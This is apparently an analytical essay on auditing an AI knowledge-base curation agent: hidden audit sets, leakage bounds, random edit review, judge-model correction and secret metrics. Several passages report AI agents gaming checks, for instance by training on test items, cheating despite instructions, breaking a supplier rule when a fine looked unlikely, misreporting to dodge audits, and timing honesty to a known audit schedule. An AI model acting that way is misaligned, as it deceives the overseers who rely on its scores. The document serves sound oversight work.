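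To keep the limit at 0.05 with 52 pass/fail results, the company would need about 7,900 questions. At ten minutes per reference answer, that is over 1,300 hours of expert time. A set used only once needs about 740 questions for the same limit, so 52 uses take fewer than 11 times as many. If the company needs weekly results, reusing a large set takes much less expert time than writing a new set each week, as long as the answers stay current.

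The calculation assumes that the company draws its questions independently from the questions it cares about. Li and Long point out that many passages from one document count as one heavily weighted example. If the 500 questions came in groups of four about the same page, it would be safest to count them as only 125 independent questions, which would double every limit in the table. The limits also double if the company scores each question by the difference between the curated and frozen stores, because that score runs from −1 to 1.

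The bound also requires a finite number of possible results, and it doesn't cover leaks outside the official reports. If the agent finds the audit questions in a search log, k no longer reflects what the agent has learned.

### An attack that uses only comparisons

Gallego also shows that the bound can't be much tighter, by constructing an attack in which the developers learn only which of two versions scored higher. Suppose employees ask about travel and pensions equally often, but the audit happens to contain seven questions on travel and three on pensions. The developers compare a neutral version with one that shifts effort from pensions to travel. The travel version scores higher, so they learn that the audit overrepresents travel.

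They repeat this for other pairs of topics, then build a store that favours the more heavily tested topic in each pair. The audit score rises, but average accuracy on employees' questions doesn't change, because every gain on one topic comes with an equal loss on another.

If an audit set has N questions spread evenly across m topics, and developers can raise or lower the score on each topic by σ, the average score inflation is at least (σ/8) × √(m/N). Gallego's simulations gave about 0.56σ × √(m/N). With 100 topics, 500 questions and σ = 0.25, the minimum is 1.4 points, and the simulated rate gives about 6 points from 50 comparisons. The upper limit for 50 leaked bits is 20 points. Both the inflation from the attack and the upper limit grow with the square root of the ratio of leaked bits to questions, so a better proof could improve only the constant factor.

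A curation agent can't move accuracy between topics this precisely, but the example suggests an easy defence. If the company fixes the number of questions on each topic in proportion to how often employees ask about it, comparing topics no longer reveals anything. The agent could still favour particular pages within a topic.

Basing questions on randomly chosen documents limits how much an agent can gain by treating particular documents differently. Gallego proves that an agent that treats at most L particular items differently gains no more than 2σL × √(p/N) on average, where p is the probability of the likeliest item. With the same σ and N, an agent that treats 100 of 20,000 documents differently can gain at most 1.6 points on average, and one that does so for 1,000 documents can gain at most 16, however much feedback the agent gets. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that favours broad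 categories, such as all short pages, so the company still has to limit what it releases.

### How much inflation to expect

These limits are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts. A limit of 0.20 doesn't mean that the example company should expect its score to be 20 points too high or that it should subtract 20 points.

Experience with reusing large public tests has been reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* reports that image-recognition models kept almost the same ranking on new data, even though researchers had reused the original test, ImageNet, for years. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantially inflated scores.

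In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude-based agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets. Some agents saw a numerical score for each attempt, and others learned only whether it beat the best so far. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well or slightly better on all eight datasets. Developers may therefore lose little from coarse feedback, at least when good and bad ideas differ by a wide margin.

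Bertran and colleagues also obtained a tighter limit by allowing at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. Fifty yes-or-no results can form 2⁵⁰ different records, but only about 14 million histories are possible by the seventh improvement. With 5,000 test items, the limit was at most 4.7 points, and a version of the calculation for right-or-wrong answers lowered it to at most 2.5 points. On the five datasets covered, the measured gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points.

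By contrast, when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the test items and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the test items. In these experiments, whether the test items were secret therefore mattered more than the number of attempts.

On a very small test, repeated attempts can improve the score without real progress. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for 32 tasks, out of 107, whose results would predict an AI model's score on the full set. The agent worked from the results of six models. After each attempt, it learned only its method's error when predicting each of the six from the other five. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to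 4.00.

An audit of 500 questions lies between these cases, since it is far larger than a test with six models and smaller than every test set Bertran and colleagues used. If results are pass/fail and nothing else leaks, I think inflation of a few points is more likely than 20. But even a few points could be as large as the 4-point gain the company hoped to find.

### Paying for net improvement

A company might want to reward the agent or its vendor for improving the audit score. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, analyse a rule that pays for each gain on a fixed audit and charges for each decline. If accuracy goes from 75% to 79%, down to 76% and up to 80%, the payments are +4, −3 and +4, which add up to 5, the difference between 80 and 75. The total equals the final score minus the starting score for any number of steps, because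 each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once.

Ignoring the declines breaks the rule, because the same history would then give 8 points for an improvement of 5. Worse, an agent could delete the page on parental leave, lose 1 point of accuracy without a penalty, then restore the page and gain 1 point of reward. Doing this every week would earn it 52 points a year with no net change to the store. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, the reward added up to 1.42 when negative changes were left out and −0.07 when they were included.

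The audit set also has to stay the same. Mittal and Gupta compared the sealed audit with a reward that scored an AI model on material it had selected itself, and the self-selected score overstated progress by a factor of about 40. *WikiLoop* tests each edit on different questions, so the sum of its rewards doesn't measure net improvement either, although its penalty for losses on other pages offers some protection. When the company replaces its audit set, it should score the current store on the new set before the agent makes any more edits, and measure later changes from that score.

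Signed payments need an adjustment when a company's facts change. If outdated pages would lower accuracy by 2 points a month and the agent prevents this, accuracy stays level and the agent earns nothing. The company can instead pay for changes in the agent's lead over a baseline the agent doesn't curate. These payments still add up to the net change in that lead. A baseline that people maintain is better than a frozen copy, which goes stale.

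On a finite set of questions, total payments can exceed the real improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest error in the audit score of any version the agent could reach. The factor of 2 covers an error in the first score and another in the last. The number of payments doesn't itself raise this limit, but each released payment helps the agent find versions with inflated scores, so 2Δ is small only if the company controls the feedback.

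Mittal and Gupta showed this with an attacker that saw only released scores. It made 8,000 queries against a set of 200 items, and they measured how far its apparent progress exceeded its progress on fresh items, in units of prediction error. The threshold, 2Δ, was 1.64:

| How the evaluators released scores | Excess over real progress | Runs above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score on the same items each time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
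| Score on a fresh sample each time | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score at the end | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh samples cut the excess by more than half and kept the remainder below the threshold. A larger set also helped, since the attack always succeeded with up to 800 items and never with 3,200 or more.

The zero for rounding comes from a single attack, so it may not hold for others. Blum and Hardt prove that their majority-vote attack works even if the leaderboard rounds scores to steps as large as 1/√N, which is about 4.5 percentage points for 500 questions. Rounding to whole percentages would therefore not reliably protect the example company.

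None of these rules makes a hidden audit suitable as a training reward for individual edits. At 1,000 edits a week and 10 bits per reward, the audit would leak 520,000 bits a year, and keeping to a limit of 0.05 would require about 72 million questions. The company should train the agent on separate questions and use the hidden set only to check the result. If it pays a vendor by audit score, it should do so rarely, because each payment reveals the score.

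### A release policy

The example company could divide access like this:

| Who | What they see | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its developers | Everything about a separate practice set | At any time |
| The agent and its developers | An alarm if accuracy on 500 hidden questions falls below a fixed level | Weekly, until the third alarm |
| Managers who decide on the contract | Full results on a new set of 800 questions | Once, before renewal |
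| One or two people who hold the hidden sets | Everything | At any time |

The weekly alarm follows SparseValidate, a second method from Dwork and colleagues, which limits both the number of checks and the number of failures. Most weeks the developers hear nothing, and they learn little from this because they expected it. If the company retires the set after three alarms, the tree of possible versions over 52 weeks contains about 23,500 instead of 2⁵³. This lowers the limit on inflation from 0.20 to 0.11, about the same as for 12 monthly results.

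Developers will want to know what caused an alarm. Suppose each alarm comes with one of 40 topics and one of five types of failure. The limit rises to about 0.15, which is probably acceptable because an alarm without any explanation is hard to act on. A list of failed questions would raise the limit far more, so the company should release one only when it is ready to retire the set.

The people who hold the sets will know the exact scores, which is safe only if they don't influence the agent. If they tell a manager that accuracy has dropped 3 points and the manager asks for more work on HR pages, the developers have learned something about the result. The company should log every such message and add the bits it reveals to the total.

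ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles, used two hidden sets in 2025. One determined the public standings during the competition, and the other determined the winners at the end. Entrants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. A company running a vendor trial could likewise reserve a separate set for the deciding audit and require each vendor to hand over its final version before anyone runs it. The separate set also guards against leaks through outside services. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the tasks behind the public standings had passed through commercial APIs and might have leaked.

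To decide when to retire a set, the company first chooses the largest inflation it can tolerate. With a limit of 0.10, it can release nine pass/fail results from a set of 500 questions, or 52 from a set of 2,000. It should retire a set early if someone outside the audit team sees the questions, or if the agent finds them in the store. A retired set is still useful. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a development set after each round.

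Before retiring a set, the company can measure how much its scores have inflated by testing the same store on 200 newly written questions and using the frozen copy to adjust for difficulty. A gap of up to about 7 points between the old and new questions could be chance, even before counting the error that the adjustment adds. The check can therefore detect large inflation, but it can't show that a 4-point gain is real.

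## Expert review of randomly chosen edits

Expert review of random edits stays reliable longer than a hidden audit set, because there are new edits every week and past verdicts don't help anyone predict which ones the company will sample next. Reviewers can also find damage that no audit question covers.

The company should sample edits rather than pages, because a sample of existing pages can never include one that a curation agent has deleted. The quality checklist that exposed Kim's duplicates in the Consortium for Service Innovation's example has this limitation, since reviewers apply it to a sample of existing articles.

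### Drawing and reviewing the sample

At the example company, a weekly review could run like this:

1. The store's own software logs every edit, with the page as it was before and after. The agent can't write to the log.
2. Once the week's edits are final, someone outside the agent's team draws 50 of them with a random-number generator.
3. That person adds 25 edits made by employees and removes names, times and edit summaries from all 75.
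4. Reviewers who know the subject get both versions of the page and the primary records, such as the signed policy.
5. They mark each edit as useful, pointless or harmful, and write down why.
6. A second reviewer, who doesn't know the first verdict, marks 15 of the 75 again.

At six minutes an edit, the review takes nine hours a week. At €40 an hour, it costs €360 a week, or about 7 cents for each question employees ask.

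The edits for review are drawn only after all the edits have been made, because an agent that knew which ones reviewers would see could take care over those and rush the rest. Including employees' edits keeps reviewers from assuming that the agent made every edit, and it provides a comparison. If reviewers judge 3% of each group harmful, the agent is probably no worse than the staff, as long as both make similar kinds of edit. Reviewers may still recognise the agent's style, so the company can ask them to guess who made each edit. If they are usually right, it should trust the comparison less.

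### How many reviews are enough

If a share p of all edits is harmful, the chance that n random reviews include at least one harmful edit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of edits are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one harmful edit, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Reviewers also have to recognise the harm. If they recognise only two-thirds of harmful edits, the chances of catching at least one fall to 49% and 87%.

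By the same formula, if reviewers check 50 edits and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful edits could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). If they check 150 and find none, it could still be 2%.

Estimating the rate of harmful edits takes more reviews than finding one example. If reviewers find three harmful edits among 150, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 5.7%. The company would need about 1,140 reviews of each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate, which would take 23 weeks per version at 50 reviews a week. Weekly review is therefore a poor way to choose between two similar prompts, though it will soon expose a version that damages one page in five.

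Rare, severe deletions are the hardest errors to catch by random review. Suppose one of the 1,000 edits made each week deletes something like the procedure for reporting a data breach. A random sample of 50 edits has a 5% chance of including that deletion, so reviewers would take 20 weeks on average to see one. If only 30 of the weekly edits are deletions, reviewers could check all of them in perhaps three hours. The company can also send reviewers every edit to the 300 documents it has listed as critical, and keep deleted pages in an archive until someone has approved their removal.

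### Sampling risky edits more often

Deletions are the extreme case of a general method, which is to review each type of edit at a rate that reflects its risk. A month of reviews might look like this:

| Type of edit | Edits | Reviewed | Harmful edits found | Weight | Estimated harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags and links | 2,400 | 48 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| New or reworded pages | 1,200 | 60 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
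| Merges | 280 | 70 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Deletions | 120 | 120 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 4,000 | 298 | 18 | | 80 |

Reviewers found harm in 18 of 298 edits, or 6%, but this rate is far too high for the store as a whole because they mainly reviewed risky edits. The weights correct for this. The weight for each type of edit is the number of edits of that type divided by the number reviewed, so each harmful merge found counts as four. The corrected estimate is 80 harmful edits out of 4,000, or 2%.

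The correction is unbiased because a harmful edit that reviewers see with probability π adds 1/π to the estimated count if they see it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is exactly 1. This works only if every edit has some chance of review. Where that chance is small, a single harmful edit can change the estimate a lot. One harmful link among the 48 would have added 50 edits to the count and raised the estimated rate from 2% to about 3.3%.

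The agent must not be able to choose the risk category of its own edits. If the company reviews a smaller share of edits labelled "minor", and the agent writes the labels, it can avoid scrutiny by calling a merge a wording fix. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar problem in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked AI models how much each part of a question had influenced the models' answer, then checked some of these reports by changing the relevant part and seeing whether the answer changed.

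The checks were noisy, so even an honest report could lose marks. When the checks went mainly to the parts a model reported as important, it could avoid them by reporting zero importance. A simulated agent that maximised its score falsely reported zero for 36.9% of the parts. When 10% of the checks were assigned regardless of the agent's reports, about 98% of its reports were truthful. The example company can get the same protection by having software classify edits from the actual changes and by keeping a minimum review rate for every type of edit.

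### Correcting a judge model's marks

A judge model could mark all 4,000 edits cheaply, but its marks may be wrong or inflated. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a random sample of expert marks to correct the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average on all edits − (judge's average on the sample − experts' average on the sample).

Suppose the judge rates 3,800 of the month's 4,000 edits useful, an average of 0.95. Experts review 200 edits drawn at random. The judge rates 194 of these useful (0.97), and the experts rate 170 useful (0.85). The judge's average is 0.12 too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the month is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83.

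This is lower than the experts' 0.85 because the sampled edits were probably a little better than usual. The judge gave them 0.97, compared with 0.95 for all edits.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Because the sample is random, the judge's expected average on it equals the judge's average over all edits. The two judge terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the experts' average, whose expected value is the true share. If an agent has learned to use words that the judge scores highly, the judge's average rises as much on the sample as on the other edits, on average, so the inflation does not bias the estimate.

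The argument would fail if the sample weren't random, for instance because reviewers skipped the long merges. It would also fail if developers tuned the judge on the same 200 expert marks, because the gap would then look smaller than it is on other edits.

A worse judge does make the estimate less precise. For yes-or-no marks, the variance is

p(1 − p)/N + (D − b²)/n,

where p is the share of edits the judge approves, N the number it marks, D the share on which it disagrees with the experts, b the average gap between them, and n the number of expert reviews. Chen and colleagues assume that the experts' sample is separate from the N edits, but with 200 out of 4,000 the overlap makes little difference. If 83% of edits are really useful, the 95% margins of error are roughly:

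| Judge | Edits it approves | Disagreement with experts | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (experts alone) | – | – | ±5.2 |
| Reliable | 84% | 6% | ±3.6 |
| Partly fooled | 95% | 12% | ±4.6 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 17% | ±5.2 |
| Marks at random | 50% | 50% | ±8.8 |

An agent that games the judge thus gains nothing on average, but the company needs about 1.6 times as many expert reviews to regain the precision it had with a reliable judge. If the agent fools the judge completely, the judge gives every edit full marks and the formula returns the experts' average.

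A judge that marks at random is worse than none. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all edits − judge's average on the sample).

In the example, λ = 1 gives 0.83 as before, λ = 0.5 gives 0.84, and λ = 0, which ignores the judge, gives 0.85. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and they derive the weight that minimizes its variance.

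Experts have to measure the gap again for every version of the agent. Suppose the judge approved 88% of the previous version's edits and was too generous by 2 points, so the true figure was about 86%. The judge then approves 95% of the new version's edits. If the company saves money by reusing the 2-point correction, it gets 93% and concludes that quality has risen by 7 points. If experts reviewed a new sample, the company would get 83% and see that quality had fallen by 3 points.

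Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions and scored each judge's reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means its verdicts are uninformative. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates made the better model appear worse with high confidence. Fiedler also shows that a given mismatch does more damage when the judge is weaker.

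A judge can be too generous even if nobody has gamed it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), when most of the examples in a judge's instructions were accepted answers, its acceptance rate rose to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one test and 19.5 on another. Using mostly rejected answers had no comparable effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers.

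### The review rate that deters

So far the reviews only measure quality. They can also discourage bad edits, but that depends on different numbers.

Let g be what a vendor gains when a careless edit goes unnoticed, L what it loses when a reviewer catches one, and r the chance of being caught. A careless edit earns the vendor, on average,

(1 − r) × g − r × L.

This is zero or less when r is at least g/(g + L). Suppose skipping the check of an edit against its sources saves the vendor €0.40 in computing, and the contract deducts €20 for every harmful edit that reviewers find. Skipping the check stops paying once the company catches 0.40/20.40, or about 2%, of such edits. With a deduction of €4, it would have to catch 9%. If reviewers recognise only two-thirds of the harmful edits they see, the company must review 1.5 times as many edits to catch the same share.

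The precision of the estimated harm rate depends mainly on how many edits the company reviews, but deterrence depends on the share it reviews. Reviewing 50 of 1,000 edits, or 5%, deters the vendor from cutting corners if the deduction is at least €7.60. If the agent's output grows to 10,000 edits a week, 50 reviews still measure the harm rate about as precisely, but they cover only 0.5% of edits, so the deduction would have to be about €80. The deduction has to be large enough for each type of edit separately, since the vendor can cut corners on the types reviewed least often. If the company reviews one in 50 tags or links, the €20 deduction is only just enough, even if reviewers miss nothing.

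### When an AI agent responds to a penalty

The calculation assumes someone who wants to avoid the loss. That is reasonable for a vendor, but much less certain for the agent itself.

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision, however vividly the prompt describes it. In 240 runs with two AI models on 60 office-type tasks, wording about incentives made no detectable difference to success (p = 0.62). Changing what the models had to work with, including their computing budget, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

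Su measured whether agents could do a task. When an agent has to choose between following a rule and saving money, mentioning penalties can strongly affect its choice, sometimes in the wrong direction. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend a supplier under a rule requiring environmental certification. The certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others.

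When the prompt gave only the rule, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it chose one only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it again chose one every time. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but the drop is far too large to be chance. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the firmly worded rule regardless of the fine. The example company should therefore tell its agent plainly not to delete a page without checking the sources, and leave the review rate and the deduction out of the prompt.

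Zhang and colleagues found that current models are poor at working out the incentives created by audits of self-reports. When a table listed the expected payoff of each possible report, five commercial models almost always picked the one with the highest payoff. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they adapted much less.

In *CheatBench* (2026), a comparison of nine agents, adding "Don't cheat!" to the task could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others.

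*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a more promising arrangement for AI merchants in an online marketplace. A merchant that invents a product claim loses reputation and sales. It sees this loss, and a reflection step then leads it to remove claims it can't support.

A curation agent can respond to a loss only if the loss reaches it through a channel such as its training reward or its memory. Otherwise, only the vendor or the developers can respond. Developers who see individual verdicts learn which kinds of harm reviewers overlook, and a version selected using those verdicts may do more of those kinds of harm.

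### Third-party auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on deterrence concerns people. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an annual environmental audit. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories:

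- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the measurements. The other factories reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than an honest audit would have cost.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
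- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles. Their readings for 73% of factories were suspiciously close to the limit but still under it. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the factories were over the limit.

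The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued. At factories under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The factories responded as well. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extreme readings account for part of that drop, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

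Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They have some evidence about the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution at the treated factories jumped just when it began. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat measurements would give an auditor little reason to be honest if factories could still hire whoever was most lenient.

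A vendor that picks and pays the people who review its agent's edits is in the same position as the Gujarat factories. The example company should assign reviewers itself, at random, and pay them the same amount whatever they find. The second reviews in the weekly procedure serve the same purpose as the engineers' repeat visits and also cover 20%. The experiment can't show that an AI agent would respond as the factories did, but it suggests that independence and repeat checks make reviewers' reports more honest, which the company needs either way.

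### What happens when the schedule is public

The Gujarat auditors knew how often engineers would check them, but not when. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate what happens without that uncertainty. An organisation reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor compares some of the reports with the truth. The auditor raises an alarm if the gap exceeds

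1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n),

where r is the reported figure and n the number of cases behind it.

An organisation can report honestly in the rounds the auditor will check and add 5 points in the others. When the organisation knew the schedule, none of five audit policies caught this strategy. One of the five chose its rounds at random but published the list. Another audited every round after a suspicious result, but there never was one because the organisation reported honestly whenever it expected an audit.

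Burnat and Davidson then kept the random list private and tried two simple replacement strategies: inflating every report, and guessing which rounds to report honestly. The auditor caught both in all 30 simulated runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for inflating and 2.1 for guessing.

Secrecy didn't help against a strategy that weakens the evidence. If the organisation bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the allowed gap grows from about 3 points to 10, so an inflation of 5 points goes unnoticed even in audited rounds. Only one policy caught this, by flagging any report based on fewer than 500 cases, but it would also flag an honest organisation that had few cases.

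A vendor could do the same by reporting the quality of its agent's edits each month but omitting any it labels "experimental". The company can prevent this by taking the edits from its own log and fixing the number of reviews in advance.

All the numbers in the benchmark are invented, and its strategies don't learn and have no gains or losses attached. The benchmark can therefore show which kinds of cheating an audit would miss, but not how common they are or whether they would be worth the effort.

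### What reviewers miss

PPI corrects for the judge's errors but assumes the experts' marks are correct. If the agent learns to fool the experts, the estimate will be biased, and no formula can detect the bias. Experts are an imperfect standard even without gaming. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human graders are prone to authority bias and tend to overlook misinformation.

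Edit summaries give the agent an easy way to persuade a reviewer. A summary such as "Removed outdated Berlin exception, per current HR policy" suggests that the agent checked the policy, and a busy reviewer may not look it up. But summaries can also be informative. In the experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, 96% of 6,743 rule violations came with an explanation that mentioned the rule, usually to justify overriding it. Reviewers should therefore give a first verdict without the summary, then read it and say whether they have changed their mind. If they often change their verdict from "harmful" to "useful" and a second expert disagrees with the new verdict, the summaries are misleading them.

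Tired reviewers approve too many edits. The company can test for this by shuffling the edits, so that harmful ones are equally likely early and late in a session, and comparing how many reviewers find in each half. Suppose that over a quarter they find ten in the first halves of their sessions and three in the second halves. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so it would suggest fatigue without proving it, and shortening the sessions would be an easy precaution.

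Harm from what the agent removed is probably the easiest to miss. A merged page on parental leave may be accurate, clear and shorter than the two it replaced, with nothing on it to show that the Berlin rule is gone. Reviewers should see the deleted sentences first and note, for each fact in them, where it now appears or which record shows that it no longer applies. If this takes 15 minutes per merge instead of six, the 70 merges in the monthly sample need 17.5 hours instead of seven. The extra time is worth spending because merges accounted for 32 of the estimated 80 harmful edits.

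Second reviews give a rough idea of how much reviewers miss. The example company collects 195 of them in a quarter. Suppose each reviewer marks six of these edits as harmful, and they agree on four. Each has then found two-thirds of the harmful edits that the other found. If they make their mistakes independently, the total number of harmful edits is about 6 × 6/4 = 9. Together they have found eight, which leaves about one that neither found.

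With numbers this small, the estimate could easily be off by several edits. It will also be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as they might with deleted text. Planting known errors among the edits directly measures how often reviewers miss them.

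## Rotating and withholding metrics

Random review keeps an agent from knowing which edits reviewers will read. A company can also keep the agent and its developers from knowing which metrics will count in a given month.

A company might want to rotate or withhold its metrics because people can game a published formula. U.S. News has ranked American law schools with public weights: 40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for graduates' jobs and 15% for faculty resources. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe how schools responded. Some admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

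### Four ways to hide what counts

Secret weights on known metrics are the easiest to set up and to work out. Suppose a store scores 80 for links and 60 for facts, and the company reports a total of 78. If the weights add up to 1, they must be 0.9 and 0.1. With ten metrics, nine totals are enough as long as the scores vary independently, so a vendor that receives exact monthly totals could work out the weights within a year. Rounding the totals makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

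Drawing metrics at random each period changes the weights before developers can exploit them. Suppose the company draws three metrics each month from a pool of 12. The last draw doesn't help developers predict the next one, but if the company announces which metrics counted, they can still learn what is in the pool. The chance that a given metric has not been drawn after t months is 0.75^t, so on average developers will have seen about ten of the 12 after six months and nearly all of them after a year.

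When metrics are replaced on a schedule, the agent still knows all the current ones until the next change. At the example company, the agent can make 13,000 edits in a quarter, and a team that tests ten prompts a week can try 130. The agent can also exploit a schedule it knows in advance. If the company rewards new articles in spring and the removal of duplicates in summer, the agent can write duplicates in spring, delete them in summer and be rewarded both times. Replacement still makes sense when a metric has stopped working, but the company shouldn't announce the date.

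An agent has no incentive to game a metric that the company records but never rewards. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, illustrate the risk of gaming with the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known the threshold for an alarm, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it.

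The protection lasts only while the results don't influence the agent, whether through a reward or through a manager's request to the developers. Unrewarded metrics are most useful for checking the rewarded ones. If the share of pages with a recent date rises from 60% to 95% while the share of sampled facts that match the primary records stays at 88%, someone should check how the agent has been changing the dates.

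### The argument from unseen examinations

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 for keeping civil service candidates uncertain about what their tests would cover. In a passage that Ederer and colleagues quote, he says this would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part" of the field.

Bevan and Hood revived the argument for England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001, the government gave each NHS organisation a star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, and poor results put managers' jobs at risk. Targets produced some odd behaviour. For example, a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours meant that, in many places, patients could not book an appointment further ahead than that. A voter confronted Prime Minister Tony Blair about this in 2005.

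*Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) reports that in the first two years of the star ratings, hospital managers knew only that the ratings would reflect the government's stated priorities. They learned more only about a week before publication. Critics wanted the full specifications before the start of each financial year. Bevan and Hood compare this to demanding that every speed camera have a sign showing when it operates and what speed triggers it. They would rather treat hospitals like students facing an unseen exam, who are safest if they study the whole syllabus.

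In their later paper, Bevan and Hood say that publishing the targets in advance "seems to have" made gaming worse. This cautious judgement is based on one health service, and many other things changed in those years.

The examination argument also depends on students wanting to avoid risk. A student who cares only about the average mark might do better by studying the easiest topics and accepting a terrible result when the others come up.

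### The Ederer, Holden and Meyer model

Ederer and colleagues work out when this kind of uncertainty helps. In their model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks, such as repairing links and checking facts. Effort on one task is λ times as burdensome to the agent as effort on the other, and only the agent knows which task is less burdensome. The employer wants both done, so the task that gets less effort counts δ times as much to the employer as the task that gets more. The employer sees a noisy score for each task and pays a fixed amount per point.

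If the employer pays the same for both tasks, the agent works only on the easier one. Paying λ times as much for the harder task would fix this, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. If the employer offers two formulas and lets the agent choose, an agent that finds links easier will pick the formula that pays extra for links. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published formulas of this kind gets both types of agent to work on both tasks.

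Now suppose the employer flips a coin between two pay rules. One puts a weight of 0.9 on links and 0.1 on facts, and the other reverses the weights. The agent has to choose its effort before it learns the result. If it works only on links, it earns either a lot or very little. A cautious agent will therefore do some of both, as insurance. With a larger weight a and a smaller weight b, the difference in effort between the two tasks is

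ln[(λa − b)/(a − λb)] / (r(a − b)),

where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. If the costlier task takes 25% more effort, the model gives these results:

| Dislike of risk (r) | Share of effort on the cheaper task |
|---|---|
| Below 0.79 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 8 | 55% |

The values of r depend on the units of pay, so only the pattern matters. The more the agent dislikes risk, the more evenly it works. If it doesn't mind risk at all, the coin flip changes nothing.

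Opacity costs money because a cautious agent demands higher pay when its income is uncertain. Unequal weights also increase the effect of luck on the result. If the errors in the two scores are independent, equal weights give a variance from luck 0.5 times that of a single score, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82 times.

A published formula does better than the coin flip under any of these three conditions:

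- The employer knows which task the agent finds cheaper, or knows that they cost the same. It can then set suitable weights without adding risk.
- The agent doesn't dislike risk enough for the coin flip to make it work on both tasks.
- The employer's need for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for the cheaper task (δ is no larger than λ). If checking facts takes 25% more effort but neglecting them matters only 10% more, it is better to let the agent specialise.

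Even when none of the three conditions holds, opacity is not always better. Ederer and colleagues prove that it is better when the two tasks are almost equally hard for the agent, when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the scores are precise, or when measurement errors are tiny or almost identical for both tasks.

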